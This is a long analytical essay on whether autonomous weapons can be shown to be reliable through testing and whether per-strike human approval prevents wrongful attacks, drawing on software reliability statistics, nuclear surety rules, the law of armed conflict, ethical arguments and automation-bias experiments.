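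The upper bound is pessimistic, since the true rate may be much lower. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, preferred a Bayesian calculation, which averages over all the rates consistent with the evidence. They began with an observer who knows nothing about the system. After it runs for $t$ hours without failure, this observer should assign a probability of $t/(t+s)$ to another $s$ hours without failure. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of running for 1,000 more. Applied to trials instead of hours, the formula implies that after 30,000 trials without error, there is a 62.5% chance of at least one wrong strike in the next 50,000.

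### Why war weakens the bound

The rule of three assumes that the drone will meet the same mix of situations in war as in testing. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another. When they wrote, nobody knew how to use a failure rate measured in one environment to predict the rate in another. If the drone passes 30,000 trials over a desert range, the tester has good evidence about how it performs in deserts but much less about how it would perform at a port, where it will pick up signals from cargo ships and an airport.

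An enemy makes this worse by causing situations that were rare in testing to occur often in combat. Suppose the drones mistake one unusual civilian signal for a hostile radar, and the signal comes up in 1 of every 100,000 test trials. A test with 30,000 trials would miss the fault about three times in four. An enemy who discovers the fault can then broadcast the signal from a hospital roof whenever the drones are overhead, and every drone that picks it up will attack the hospital.

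Senator Kelly's bill would require adversarial tests before the Pentagon fields some unsupervised weapons. Such tests are good for finding faults, but they don't produce a failure rate that a commander can rely on, because a test team's attacks are not a random sample of what an enemy will try over several years.

Software updates also undermine the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the changed program for a long time without a failure. A force that updates its target-recognition software every month and runs 100 trials a day gets only about 3,000 trials of each version. Even if there are no failures in those trials, the force cannot claim an error rate much lower than 1 in 1,000 from testing alone.

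Updates usually remove faults, but the gains shrink because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. In data from tests of a command-and-control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

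#### The same fault in every copy

Copies of a program share its faults, so they can all fail at once. Suppose 500 drones each make one strike a day for 100 days, or 50,000 strikes in all. Their program's only fault makes every drone hit the wrong target in a kind of weather that occurs on 1 day in 10,000. Each strike has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, so the expected number of wrong strikes is five, as it would be if the drones failed independently at that rate. But with the shared fault, there is a 99% chance that no strike goes wrong and a 1% chance that 500 go wrong in one day.

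Testing many copies at once doesn't reveal this kind of fault any faster. If the 500 drones fly 30,000 trials over 60 days, they have only 60 chances to meet the bad weather. A clean record shows only that the daily chance of a mass failure is below about 5%.

An engineer might try to solve the problem by having separate teams write different recognition programs and allowing a strike only when the programs agree. If two programs each go wrong once in 1,000 cases and fail independently, both will be wrong about once in a million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), explain why engineers can't assume independence. They describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million inputs through 27 versions of one program. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.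 One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. A half-burnt truck could easily confuse both recognition programs. Using two programs still helps, but nobody can calculate how much by multiplying their failure rates.

### Other sources of evidence

Simulation is the cheapest way to get more trials. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a flight-control program whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Engineers testing one copy in real time would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. That figure assumes the program handles ten inputs a second. If it instead handles one input a day, and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.32 years.

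A weapon's decisions to strike are more like the second case. If each simulated engagement took a tenth of a second, a computer could run 3 million of them in three and a half days, so the number of trials is no longer the obstacle.

Simulated engagements may still differ from real ones. Butler and Finelli also note that somebody has to determine whether each answer was correct. Checking 3 million recorded images from real operations, at one minute each, would take 50,000 hours. Programmers who build artificial scenes instead know the right answers in advance, but the scenes include only the sources of confusion they thought of.

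Testers can also use what they know about how the weapon was made. If a manufacturer has built ten similar systems that all turned out well, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a probability of $(10+1)/(10+2)$, or about 92%, of also turning out well. That leaves an 8% chance that it falls short, and the calculation assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones. They concluded that a good track record combined with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either does alone, though not dramatically more. In one of their examples, engineers who wanted an even chance of a million hours without failure, but could test for only 1,000, essentially had to already believe the system would achieve this before they started testing.

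*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

A more promising approach is to deploy the weapon in stages. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers test driverless cars on public roads with a trained operator who can take over. When the operator intervenes, the developers work out what the car would have done otherwise. An armed force could similarly start with per-action authorisation, record which targets the drone would have attacked, and investigate afterwards whether it was right. After 3,000 cases without a mistake, the force could claim an error rate below 1 in 1,000 in real conditions against a real enemy.

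This addresses the worry about unrealistic tests better than simulation does, at least until the force moves to a new region or the enemy adapts. But it is slow, and investigators cannot always find out what the target was. It also gives forces a reason to keep human approval while the evidence is missing, even if they hope to drop it later.

### Comparing the machine with people

Nobody requires an officer to make 30,000 correct decisions in a row before she may approve a strike, a test that would take more than eight years at ten decisions a day. Demanding a proven error rate of 1 in a million from the drone without measuring the officer's at all holds them to different standards. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this point for robotic surgery, where human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk to patients.

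Comparing the drone with human officers can make the statistical problem much easier. If officers approve a wrong target once in 50 decisions, a tester needs only about 150 trials without an error to show that the drone does better. The arguments about millions of trials matter only if people are already very good at the task, or if the consequences of an error are so bad that being better than a person isn't enough.

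But the tester does need to know the human error rate for the same kinds of target and in the same conditions. Kalra and Paddock could use human drivers as a benchmark because official figures record both road deaths and the distance Americans drive, nearly 3 trillion miles a year. An armed force would need to count its officers' decisions as well as their mistakes, and human error rates are rarely measured this carefully. Even if the error rates were equal, the risks would differ. Officers who share training and intelligence reports will make some of the same mistakes, but they are less likely than 500 copies of one program to make the same mistake at the same time.

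### Accidents and unauthorised use of nuclear weapons

The United States sets limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion that are far too strict for testing alone to confirm. The latest are in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved on 5 August. Before a weapon receives the signals that enable it, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must be no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. In a credible accident, such as a plane crash, the limit is one in a million. If the weapon's high explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must also be no more than one in a million. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its nuclear handbook, lists the same limits for all American nuclear weapons.

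The limits date from 1968, and engineers soon realised that they could not check them by counting accidents. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, explains that there had been too few accidents for a meaningful estimate. By the rule of three, even 100 accidents without a nuclear detonation would show only that the chance of a detonation per accident was below about 3%.

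The absence of accidental nuclear explosions was also poor evidence that the risk was low. In 1961, a bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its bombs came down by parachute. The breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms, and only one switch prevented a nuclear explosion.

Sandia's engineers responded by changing the design so that they would not have to predict every accident. They sealed the components needed for a detonation behind barriers that keep out stray electricity. Power can pass through only at a switch called a strong link, which responds to one complex signal that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. In modern designs, the weapon does not store the signal for one of these switches, so a person has to enter it. A detonation also requires parts called weak links, which are designed to fail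 before the barriers do in a fire or crash.

Engineers can then multiply failure probabilities. If two independent safety systems each fail in one accident in 1,000, both will fail in one in a million. Butler and Finelli distrusted this calculation for software but thought it reasonable for electrically isolated hardware. Weaver warns that it works only if the systems fail independently, which becomes harder to achieve as designs grow more complex.

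The public part of the Department of Energy's order, however, sets no acceptable probability for deliberate unauthorised use. It instead requires "positive measures", meaning design features, procedures and other controls meant to prevent malevolent acts. The order states that absolute prevention cannot be guaranteed, and a classified attachment specifies how long the controls must delay an intruder. The Department of Defense's measures include electronic locks that need a code before anyone can arm the weapon, and launch codes that missile crews must receive from outside. At least two qualified people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to spot an unauthorised step by the other.

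The difference is probably because accidents have something like a natural frequency, while a person who wants to misuse a weapon will look for the weakest control. A low average failure rate gives little protection against someone who can find the one case that fails, whether that is the person misusing the weapon or the enemy with the transmitter on the hospital roof.

Every switch added as a barrier is another part that could stop the weapon from working when its owner wants to use it. According to Weaver, the US Army resisted additional safety switches on missile warheads in the late 1950s for this reason, and by 1990 only half of the American stockpile had the new safety design. Barriers could be a bigger drawback for an autonomous drone, which armed forces may want precisely because it can act when nobody can send it a code.

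Some barriers would still work without a radio link. A faulty clock let the drone strike a radar at 16:10. A separate timer that cut power to the warhead at 16:00 would have prevented that strike, and engineers could test a timer far more thoroughly than target-recognition software. However, the timer would not have prevented the drone from hitting the wrong target at 15:30.

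## What do law and ethics ask for beyond a low error rate?

The ICRC (2021) has argued that losing human control over force raises humanitarian, legal and ethical concerns. Even if testers could prove that a weapon rarely goes wrong, that would mostly address the humanitarian concern. Legal rules apply to each attack separately, so a strike can be unlawful even if the weapon has an excellent record. But neither the law nor the best-known ethical arguments quite establish that a person must approve every strike.

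### The legal argument from individual attacks

The main rules on attacks come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions include doing "everything feasible" to verify that a target is a military objective. Critics of autonomous weapons argue from these rules as follows:

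1. Every attack must satisfy all of these rules.
2. Whether it does depends on the circumstances at the time and on judgments of value, such as how much civilian harm a radar is worth.
3. Only people may make those judgments.
4. Therefore a person must judge each attack.

The second premise is hard to deny. Suppose the commander in the valley wants the radars destroyed because bombers will cross the valley at 16:00. One radar stands beside a clinic. At 14:20, destroying it might justify the risk of injuring two patients. At 14:40 her superiors cancel the raid, and by 14:50 the same strike would gain almost nothing. The drone recognises radars as well as before, but the strike has become disproportionate. It would count towards the drone's error rate only if someone later judged what destroying the radar was worth at 14:50.

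Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns against replacing judgments of this kind with statistical outputs. The briefing is about software that advises people, but the objection seems at least as strong when a weapon acts directly on the output.

Attacks on people are even harder to judge than attacks on objects such as tanks, which usually remain military objectives for hours. The ICRC notes that a soldier laying down his rifle to surrender can look much like one preparing to shoot. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate.

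#### Can a commander approve a class of targets?

One reply is that an "attack" can contain many engagements. If everything the drone does between two and four o'clock is a single attack, the officer who assessed it before launch has assessed each attack, as the argument requires. The treaty defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which doesn't settle where one attack ends and the next begins.

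The ICRC rejects this reply. It counts each time a weapon selects and engages a specific person or object as a separate attack, but holds that each of these attacks begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, the officer who launches the drone starts an unknown number of attacks at once. The ICRC therefore wants him to judge them all beforehand, which is a demanding form of standing authorisation rather than per-action authorisation.

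Sari thinks that nobody can complete the judgment at launch, whatever counts as an attack. He divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target belongs to a lawful category, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one assessed. Before launch, the officer can decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, but can't confirm that the signal at 14:50 comes from one, because nobody has detected it yet. Courts also look at particular targets. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, appeal judges refused to infer from the character of a zone that attacks there were lawful.

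Approving a class is therefore not enough. But Sari does not conclude that a person must make the rest of the legal assessment, because the treaty places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack" without restricting the instruments they use. If only people could make legal assessments, no autonomous weapon could comply, since part of the assessment always comes after launch. Legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that result, but the ICRC and most states do not.

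The ICRC could answer that matching a signal to a list is a technical task, and that the legal judgment is the officer's decision to trust the match. This argument works fairly well for the Harpy, which recognises a hostile radar by the emissions that define the category. It works less well for a weapon that recognises vehicles from learned visual features. Those features are only proxies for the legally relevant facts, so the weapon has to make a classification that the officer did not make. Sari doubts that anyone can cleanly separate the technical task from the legal judgment.

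#### When the law would require a person

Proportionality creates a more practical problem, because nobody can weigh the harm from a strike before knowing where the target is. Sari sees three options. The weapon can send its information back to a person, which takes time and a working link. It can weigh the harm itself, but he considers current AI too unsophisticated for that. Or it can call off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This would make the weapon much less useful in a city, but perhaps only slightly less useful in a nearly empty valley.

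The words "everything feasible" can also require human approval. Sari argues that, other things being equal, the law requires a person to verify a target if doing so is feasible and the person could do it more reliably than the machine. An officer with a working link and a minute to spare would have to look at the second radar. He might not have to if jamming had cut the link, or if officers were worse than the drone at recognising radars. The legal case for involving a person therefore depends partly on error rates.

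The verification duty requires attackers to make every feasible check, but it doesn't require them to be right. The states that negotiated the treaty rejected a draft requiring attackers to ensure that their targets were military, because they thought this unrealistic. So an officer who makes every feasible check hasn't breached the duty if he still hits a television van. Skipping an easy check is a breach even if the target turns out to be a genuine radar, and the officer can't defend himself by pointing out that his drones are right 99% of the time.

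### Who answers for a machine's mistakes?

When a civilian dies by mistake, the law may find that nobody did anything wrong. The philosopher Robert Sparrow feared that autonomous weapons would leave nobody to blame. In *Killer Robots* (2007) he argued roughly as follows:

1. Killing in war is permissible only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths.
2. The candidates are the programmers, the commander who sent the machine, and the machine itself.
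3. The programmers couldn't predict its choices, the commander couldn't control them, and nobody can punish a machine.
4. Therefore nobody can fairly bear responsibility, and using such weapons is wrong.

Most replies put the responsibility on the commander. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that people always control autonomous weapons, because they design them, set their missions and decide when and where to use them. He would hold commanders accountable for the missions they authorise and formalise investigations of unintended engagements. These are his own views, not Pentagon policy.

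The reply works well for a weapon with a known error rate. A commander who orders 1,000 strikes with a 2% error rate should expect about 20 to go wrong, and not knowing which ones is a poor excuse. A haulage company that knowingly sends out trucks with bad brakes is to blame when one crashes, even if it didn't know which one would.

Sparrow was mainly thinking of future machines whose choices no one could predict. A commander who used one could fairly take the blame too, because she chose a weapon she didn't understand. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind and considers it already unlawful.

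If the commander understood the risk and reasonably accepted it, perhaps nobody is to blame for the 20 wrong strikes. But officers also make honest mistakes, such as the one with the television van. Sparrow's first premise would therefore rule out even wars fought with rifles if it required a guilty person for every wrongful death. If it requires only that someone answer for the death, the commander can do so.

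Per-action authorisation makes an inquiry easier because a named person approved each strike, but it may not make blame fairer. An officer who had fifteen seconds to judge a blurred image could be blamed for a system that other people designed and bought. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

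Under the UN expert group's June draft, which Sari discusses, states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This rule ensures that someone is legally responsible, but it can't ensure that the right person is blamed.

### Dignity and mercy

Other critics think a machine wrongs the person it kills, whoever takes the blame afterwards. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that the rights to life and due process require a human to consider each decision to kill. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that machines lack morality and mortality and so shouldn't have the power of life and death over people.

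They differ in detail but all argue that killing a person without respecting his dignity wrongs him, even if he is a lawful target. On this view, respect requires that whoever decides to kill him understands what death means and could choose to spare him. They conclude that a human must decide, since a machine can't meet these requirements.

An obvious objection to the dignity argument is that victims gain little from a human decision. A gunner can kill a soldier thirty kilometres away without ever suspecting he was there. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that whether a weapon is autonomous makes little difference to the people under attack. If artillery violates the soldier's dignity, then so does much of modern warfare. If the gunner's decision to fire on that field is enough to prevent the violation, an officer who launches an autonomous drone into a valley has made a similar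 decision. The dignity argument therefore doesn't easily explain why standing authorisation is worse than per-action authorisation.

A better version of the argument concerns mercy. The law allows a soldier to shoot an enemy who is taking a bath, but soldiers sometimes refuse. Michael Walzer discusses several such cases in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). In one, the poet Robert Graves had a naked German in his sights during the First World War and disliked the idea of shooting him. An error rate can't capture what would be lost if a machine made this decision, because the German was a lawful target and killing him would count as a success.

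Graves handed his rifle to a sergeant, who shot the man. A human decision offers at most a chance of mercy, and only if the person deciding sees the target as a human being and is free to decline. An officer who approves a strike based on a thermal image of a vehicle has little opportunity to feel what Graves felt.

The dignity argument also covers more deaths than the bans people usually propose. A ban on weapons that target people would still let a machine select a tank as a target, even though the crew's deaths are just as foreseeable as those of soldiers on foot. If the argument is right, the crew have the same objection as those soldiers to a machine making the decision that kills them.

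### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define what human control would have to achieve. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they proposed two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is possible to trace the outcome to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

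They adapted these from a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people control their actions if the process that produces them is their own and responds to reasons.

Suppose the commander would not want to hit a radar with an ambulance beside it. If the drone can detect ambulances and break off, it tracks her reason. If it can't, it fails the tracking condition even if no ambulance came near a radar all afternoon. Unlike an error rate, the tracking condition covers what the drone would have done in other circumstances as well as what it did.

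Tracing could fail if nobody understands enough to answer for the strike. The designers might know that the drone can't recognise ambulances but not where the army will use it, while the officer knows the valley but is unaware of the defect.

Neither condition requires a human to authorise each action. A well-designed drone with a well-briefed commander could meet both under standing authorisation. An officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds might not improve tracking, because he would have approved whatever the image showed. The theory explains what human approval should achieve, but gives little reason to insist on approval if something else achieves it.

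Its main weakness as a basis for rules is that both conditions are matters of degree. States would have to decide how many moral reasons a drone must respond to, and they already disagree about looser wording. In one UN transcript, Greece accepts the phrase "control and human judgment" because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. In another, from September 2026, Türkiye insists that such references do not create a new legal standard or require constant direct control.

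### The case for counting deaths

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin started from human misconduct in war, citing an army survey in which about one in ten American soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating non-combatants. A robot doesn't panic or want revenge, and it can hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, because it doesn't need to protect itself. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that blocks any strike that would violate its programmed legal constraints.

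He argued that armies should use whatever means cause the fewest wrongful deaths. He thought robots could eventually cause fewer than soldiers in some narrow missions, and that armies should then use robots for those missions. He did not claim that robots were already good enough, and he later supported a moratorium until they were.

The United States argued to the UN expert group in 2018 that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians. Some of its examples, such as munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves and software that makes commanders more aware of nearby civilians, are compatible with human approval of every strike. Reducing civilian harm conflicts with requiring human approval only if the machine makes better decisions than the person who would approve them.

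#### Twenty deaths or fifty

Suppose that 1,000 engagements cause 20 wrongful deaths if the machine decides and 50 if officers decide, and that nobody disputes the figures. Defenders of per-action authorisation then need to justify a requirement that leads to 30 more wrongful deaths.

They might reject the choice, because the machine can recommend targets for officers to approve. This reduces deaths only if officers catch mistakes that the machine missed. If they prevent 5 of the 20 deaths and cause none, there are 15. If they approve everything, there are still 20, and if they can also order strikes that the machine advises against, there could be more.

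They could also question whether the number of engagements would stay at 1,000. The machine causes 2 wrongful deaths per 100 engagements and officers cause 5. If the machine is so fast and cheap that the army makes 2,500 engagements instead, it causes 50 deaths, as many as officers would cause in 1,000. This is a serious worry, but it could equally justify a cap on the number of strikes.

The distribution of risk also matters. Suppose 5,000 civilians live in the area and the officers' mistakes fall on them evenly, so each has a 1% risk of death. If the machine's mistakes were also spread evenly, each person's risk would drop to 0.4%, and the civilians would have good reason to prefer the machine. But if all 20 of its victims came from a group of 100 people who drive a type of truck that the software confuses with a radar vehicle, the risk within that group would be 20%. Its members would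 have a strong complaint, even though fewer people would die overall. Human approval might protect them, but so might fixing the software or keeping the drone away from their roads.

If the defender rejects all these ways out, she has to say that her principle justifies 30 extra deaths. The comparison with consent to surgery offers her limited support, because a patient who refuses an operation bears the consequences of his own choice, while the 30 villagers would die for a principle that nobody asked them about. She also has to say whether she would accept 300 extra deaths. If some number would change her mind, she agrees that error rates matter and disagrees only about how much.

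That position isn't absurd. Many people think torture is wrong even when it would save a few lives, but not when it would save a million. But a defender of per-action authorisation who takes this position can't claim to be protecting civilians in this case, because she is asking them to accept a greater risk for the sake of something else.

The figures also depend on the commander wanting to obey the law. Some soldiers may refuse an order to shoot prisoners, but a drone will hold its fire only if someone has programmed it to and nobody has removed the restriction. A weapon's low error rate when a careful army uses it therefore provides little reassurance about what a murderous army would do with it.

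### Missile defence and the need for speed

Even people who want strict human control commonly make an exception for missile defence. If a ship's radar detects a missile 24 kilometres away, flying at 800 metres per second, the crew have 30 seconds before it hits. If ten such missiles arrive together, an officer who has to approve each shot gets 3 seconds per missile. Requiring those approvals would come close to banning an effective defence. Deveraux calls such defence a generally accepted necessity and treats it as teamwork between people and machines, not as the use of autonomous weapons.

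A missile has nobody aboard, so shooting it down is not a lethal action. It is irreversible, but the ship's crew would have no reason to want it undone. A rule that a person must approve each killing therefore needs no exception for missile defence, while a rule covering all irreversible actions does. The gun could still mistake an aircraft with people aboard for a missile. Accepting that risk means admitting that other considerations can outweigh the need for human approval.

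A greater danger is that armies will use the same argument for attacks. The enemy sets the pace in missile defence, but a commander who buys a system to strike faster creates the time pressure herself. Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force must not create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse for skipping precautions. The briefing gives the example of Project ASGARD, a British prototype presented as cutting the time needed to find and strike a target from hours or days to minutes.

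This distinction is less clear if the enemy has bought such a system too, because a slow force may then lose soldiers. It probably helps to ask what happens if the weapon waits. Sailors die within seconds if the ship's gun waits, while a delay by the drone in the valley leaves the radar intact for now, and it may threaten someone later.

Lost communications are a similar case. The enemy jams the link, but the commander chose the weapon knowing that the link might fail. She could have set it to return if that happened, or attacked only radars that she had already located. Sari would allow her to delegate verification entirely if the military disadvantage of involving a human far outweighed the protection it gave, provided that the machine was good enough and the military benefit of the attack outweighed the likely harm to civilians. That test could cover many attacks as well as missile defence,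 and the commander would apply it to her own plans.

### Fixed lines and negotiable thresholds

A rule can be worth having even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about poison gas in *Arms and Influence* (1966). "No gas" is a limit both sides can understand without talking to each other, while "some gas" invites arguments about how much, where and when.

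The same argument applies to autonomous weapons. Rules in war work partly because each side can tell when the other has broken them. An error-rate threshold depends on test data that the weapon's owner usually controls, and on disputed judgments about which strikes were wrong. A country under pressure can revise the threshold, change the test or reclassify some of the dead. One clear breach is enough to show that someone has broken a fixed rule. States should therefore prefer a fixed rule, even if it prohibits a few machines that would have done better than people.

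Both sides cite landmines as evidence. Deveraux uses them as a precedent for weapons that kill without direct human supervision. The ICRC notes that states first tried restrictions and precautions for mines, and only later banned anti-personnel mines entirely. It also cites the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before the weapons were widely used.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two limits of its own. The first, which the ICRC has long called for, is a ban on weapons that target people, including any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. The paper also warns that weapons built to attack people could spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. The second limit would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Their status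 changes less easily than that of a civilian bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning and be an ordinary bus again by the afternoon. Earlier drafts of the UN text included this second limit, but later ones dropped it.

The cost of a fixed line depends on how badly a threshold would erode. Return to the machine that causes 20 wrongful deaths per 1,000 engagements, compared with 50 for officers. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that armies stretch the threshold until their machines cause 100. The expected number of deaths under the threshold is

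$$20(1-p) + 100p = 20 + 80p,$$

which exceeds 50 if $p$ is greater than 37.5%. If the stretched threshold led to only 60 deaths, $p$ would have to exceed 75%. The argument for a fixed line is therefore strong if armies are likely to abuse a threshold badly, and weak if they would only bend it a little. It also assumes that they would obey the line.

A rule that is easier to enforce is not necessarily easier to agree on. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026) reports that the ICRC cited a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press) reports that around 100 countries at the November review conference wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

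The argument also doesn't show that per-action authorisation is the right rule. It supports whichever rule's violations are easiest to detect, and human approval may be hard to observe. An inspector who takes a drone apart might discover that its software can recognise people, but won't learn whether anyone approved its last strike.

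## Does a human approval step prevent wrong actions?

A human approval step can stop most of a machine's wrong actions or hardly any, depending on the task, the information reviewers have and how much they trust the machine. Experiments and past accidents suggest that people often follow a machine when it is wrong, though trained people may do so less often.

### How much reviewers catch

Suppose the drone sends every radar it finds to an officer for approval, and 1% of its proposals are wrong. If officers catch 90% of the wrong ones, 0.1% of all proposals become wrong strikes. If they catch only 20%, 0.8% do. With an error rate $e$ and a catch rate $c$, the share that gets through is

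$$e(1-c).$$

Over 50,000 proposals, there would be 50 wrong strikes with the better reviewers, 400 with the worse ones, and 500 with no review.

Reviewers also refuse some correct proposals. This can cause military losses, since an enemy radar left standing may guide a missile to a friendly aircraft. These refusals can also make a catch rate look better than it is. The table assumes 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong.

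| Reviewer | Wrong strikes | Correct proposals refused | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Catches 90% of errors, refuses 5% of correct proposals | 10 | 495 | 0.1% |
| Catches 20%, refuses 5% | 80 | 495 | 0.8% |
| Catches 20%, refuses 20% | 80 | 1,980 | 1% |

The reviewer in the bottom row does no better than refusing proposals at random. He prevents 20 wrong strikes by refusing a fifth of all strikes, and those he approves are as likely to be wrong as they would be without review. An army that reports how many mistakes its officers caught should therefore also report how many valid targets they rejected.

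The catch rate falls when the officer and the machine rely on the same data. Suppose half of the drone's mistakes occur because its list of enemy signatures wrongly includes the signal of a civilian weather radar. An officer who checks proposals against the same list will catch none of those mistakes. If he still catches 90% of the others, his overall catch rate is 45%, and 0.55% of proposals become wrong strikes. Separate information helps, but probably less than one would hope, because the drone has already discarded everything that obviously isn't a radar, and the things it still mistakes for radars tend to look like radars to people too.

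### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, for example by accepting its advice despite contrary evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when the officer approves a strike on the weather radar. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. If the drone can't recognise ambulances, the officer may take the lack of an alarm to mean that there are none.

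People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, by rejecting a machine's advice when they have good reason to accept it. Kahn and her co-authors give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

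A more accurate machine can make automation bias worse. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This makes sense because an officer who has seen 900 correct proposals in a row has little reason to look hard at the next one. Suppose engineers cut the drone's error rate from 1% to 0.1%, and the officers relax so much that their catch rate drops from 90% to 20%. The share of proposals that become wrong strikes then falls only from 0.1% to 0.08%.

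### How often people give way

People can be surprisingly ready to give up their own judgment about whom to kill. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which participants flew a drone to 12 destinations. At each one they saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

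In both experiments, the robot first told participants that it could make mistakes. In the first, 135 students reversed their answers in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, 423 people online reversed their answers in 67.3% of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing.

Reversing an answer was not necessarily foolish. Suppose a participant is right 72% of the time and believes that the robot makes separate judgments and is right 85% of the time. When they disagree, she should think the robot is right with probability

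$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.28}{0.85 \times 0.28 + 0.15 \times 0.72} \approx 69\%.$$

The participant overestimated the robot's accuracy, and nothing in the simulation corrected her because participants never learned which answers were right. Participants who changed their minds had also been less sure to begin with. An officer with a well-tested drone has a much better reason to trust it, but trusting it for its accuracy will also lead him to approve many of the mistakes it still makes.

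A larger experiment used a task closer to military work. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Most then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

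People with a little knowledge of AI were the most willing to follow its advice. Their estimated probability of switching after AI advice was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. These differences are modest, and they measure how readily people follow advice rather than how often it misleads them, since a switch could correct a mistake as well as cause one.

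#### The West Point cadets

Kahn and her co-authors gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated probability of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

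Cadets did not necessarily catch the other 91.7% of the AI's mistakes. If a cadet had already made the same mistake as the AI, the experiment did not count him as following bad advice, because he had no answer to switch. In a real review, he would have approved the wrong target.

Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested their adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was still under way, while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. An army would want its officers to respond as the cadets did, if the description of the testing is accurate.

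The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and infers that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. That figure probably overstates aversion to AI advice. The 516 trials for cadets are about as many as all the easier rounds in which they received AI advice, so the count seems to include people who were already right and had no reason to change their answer.

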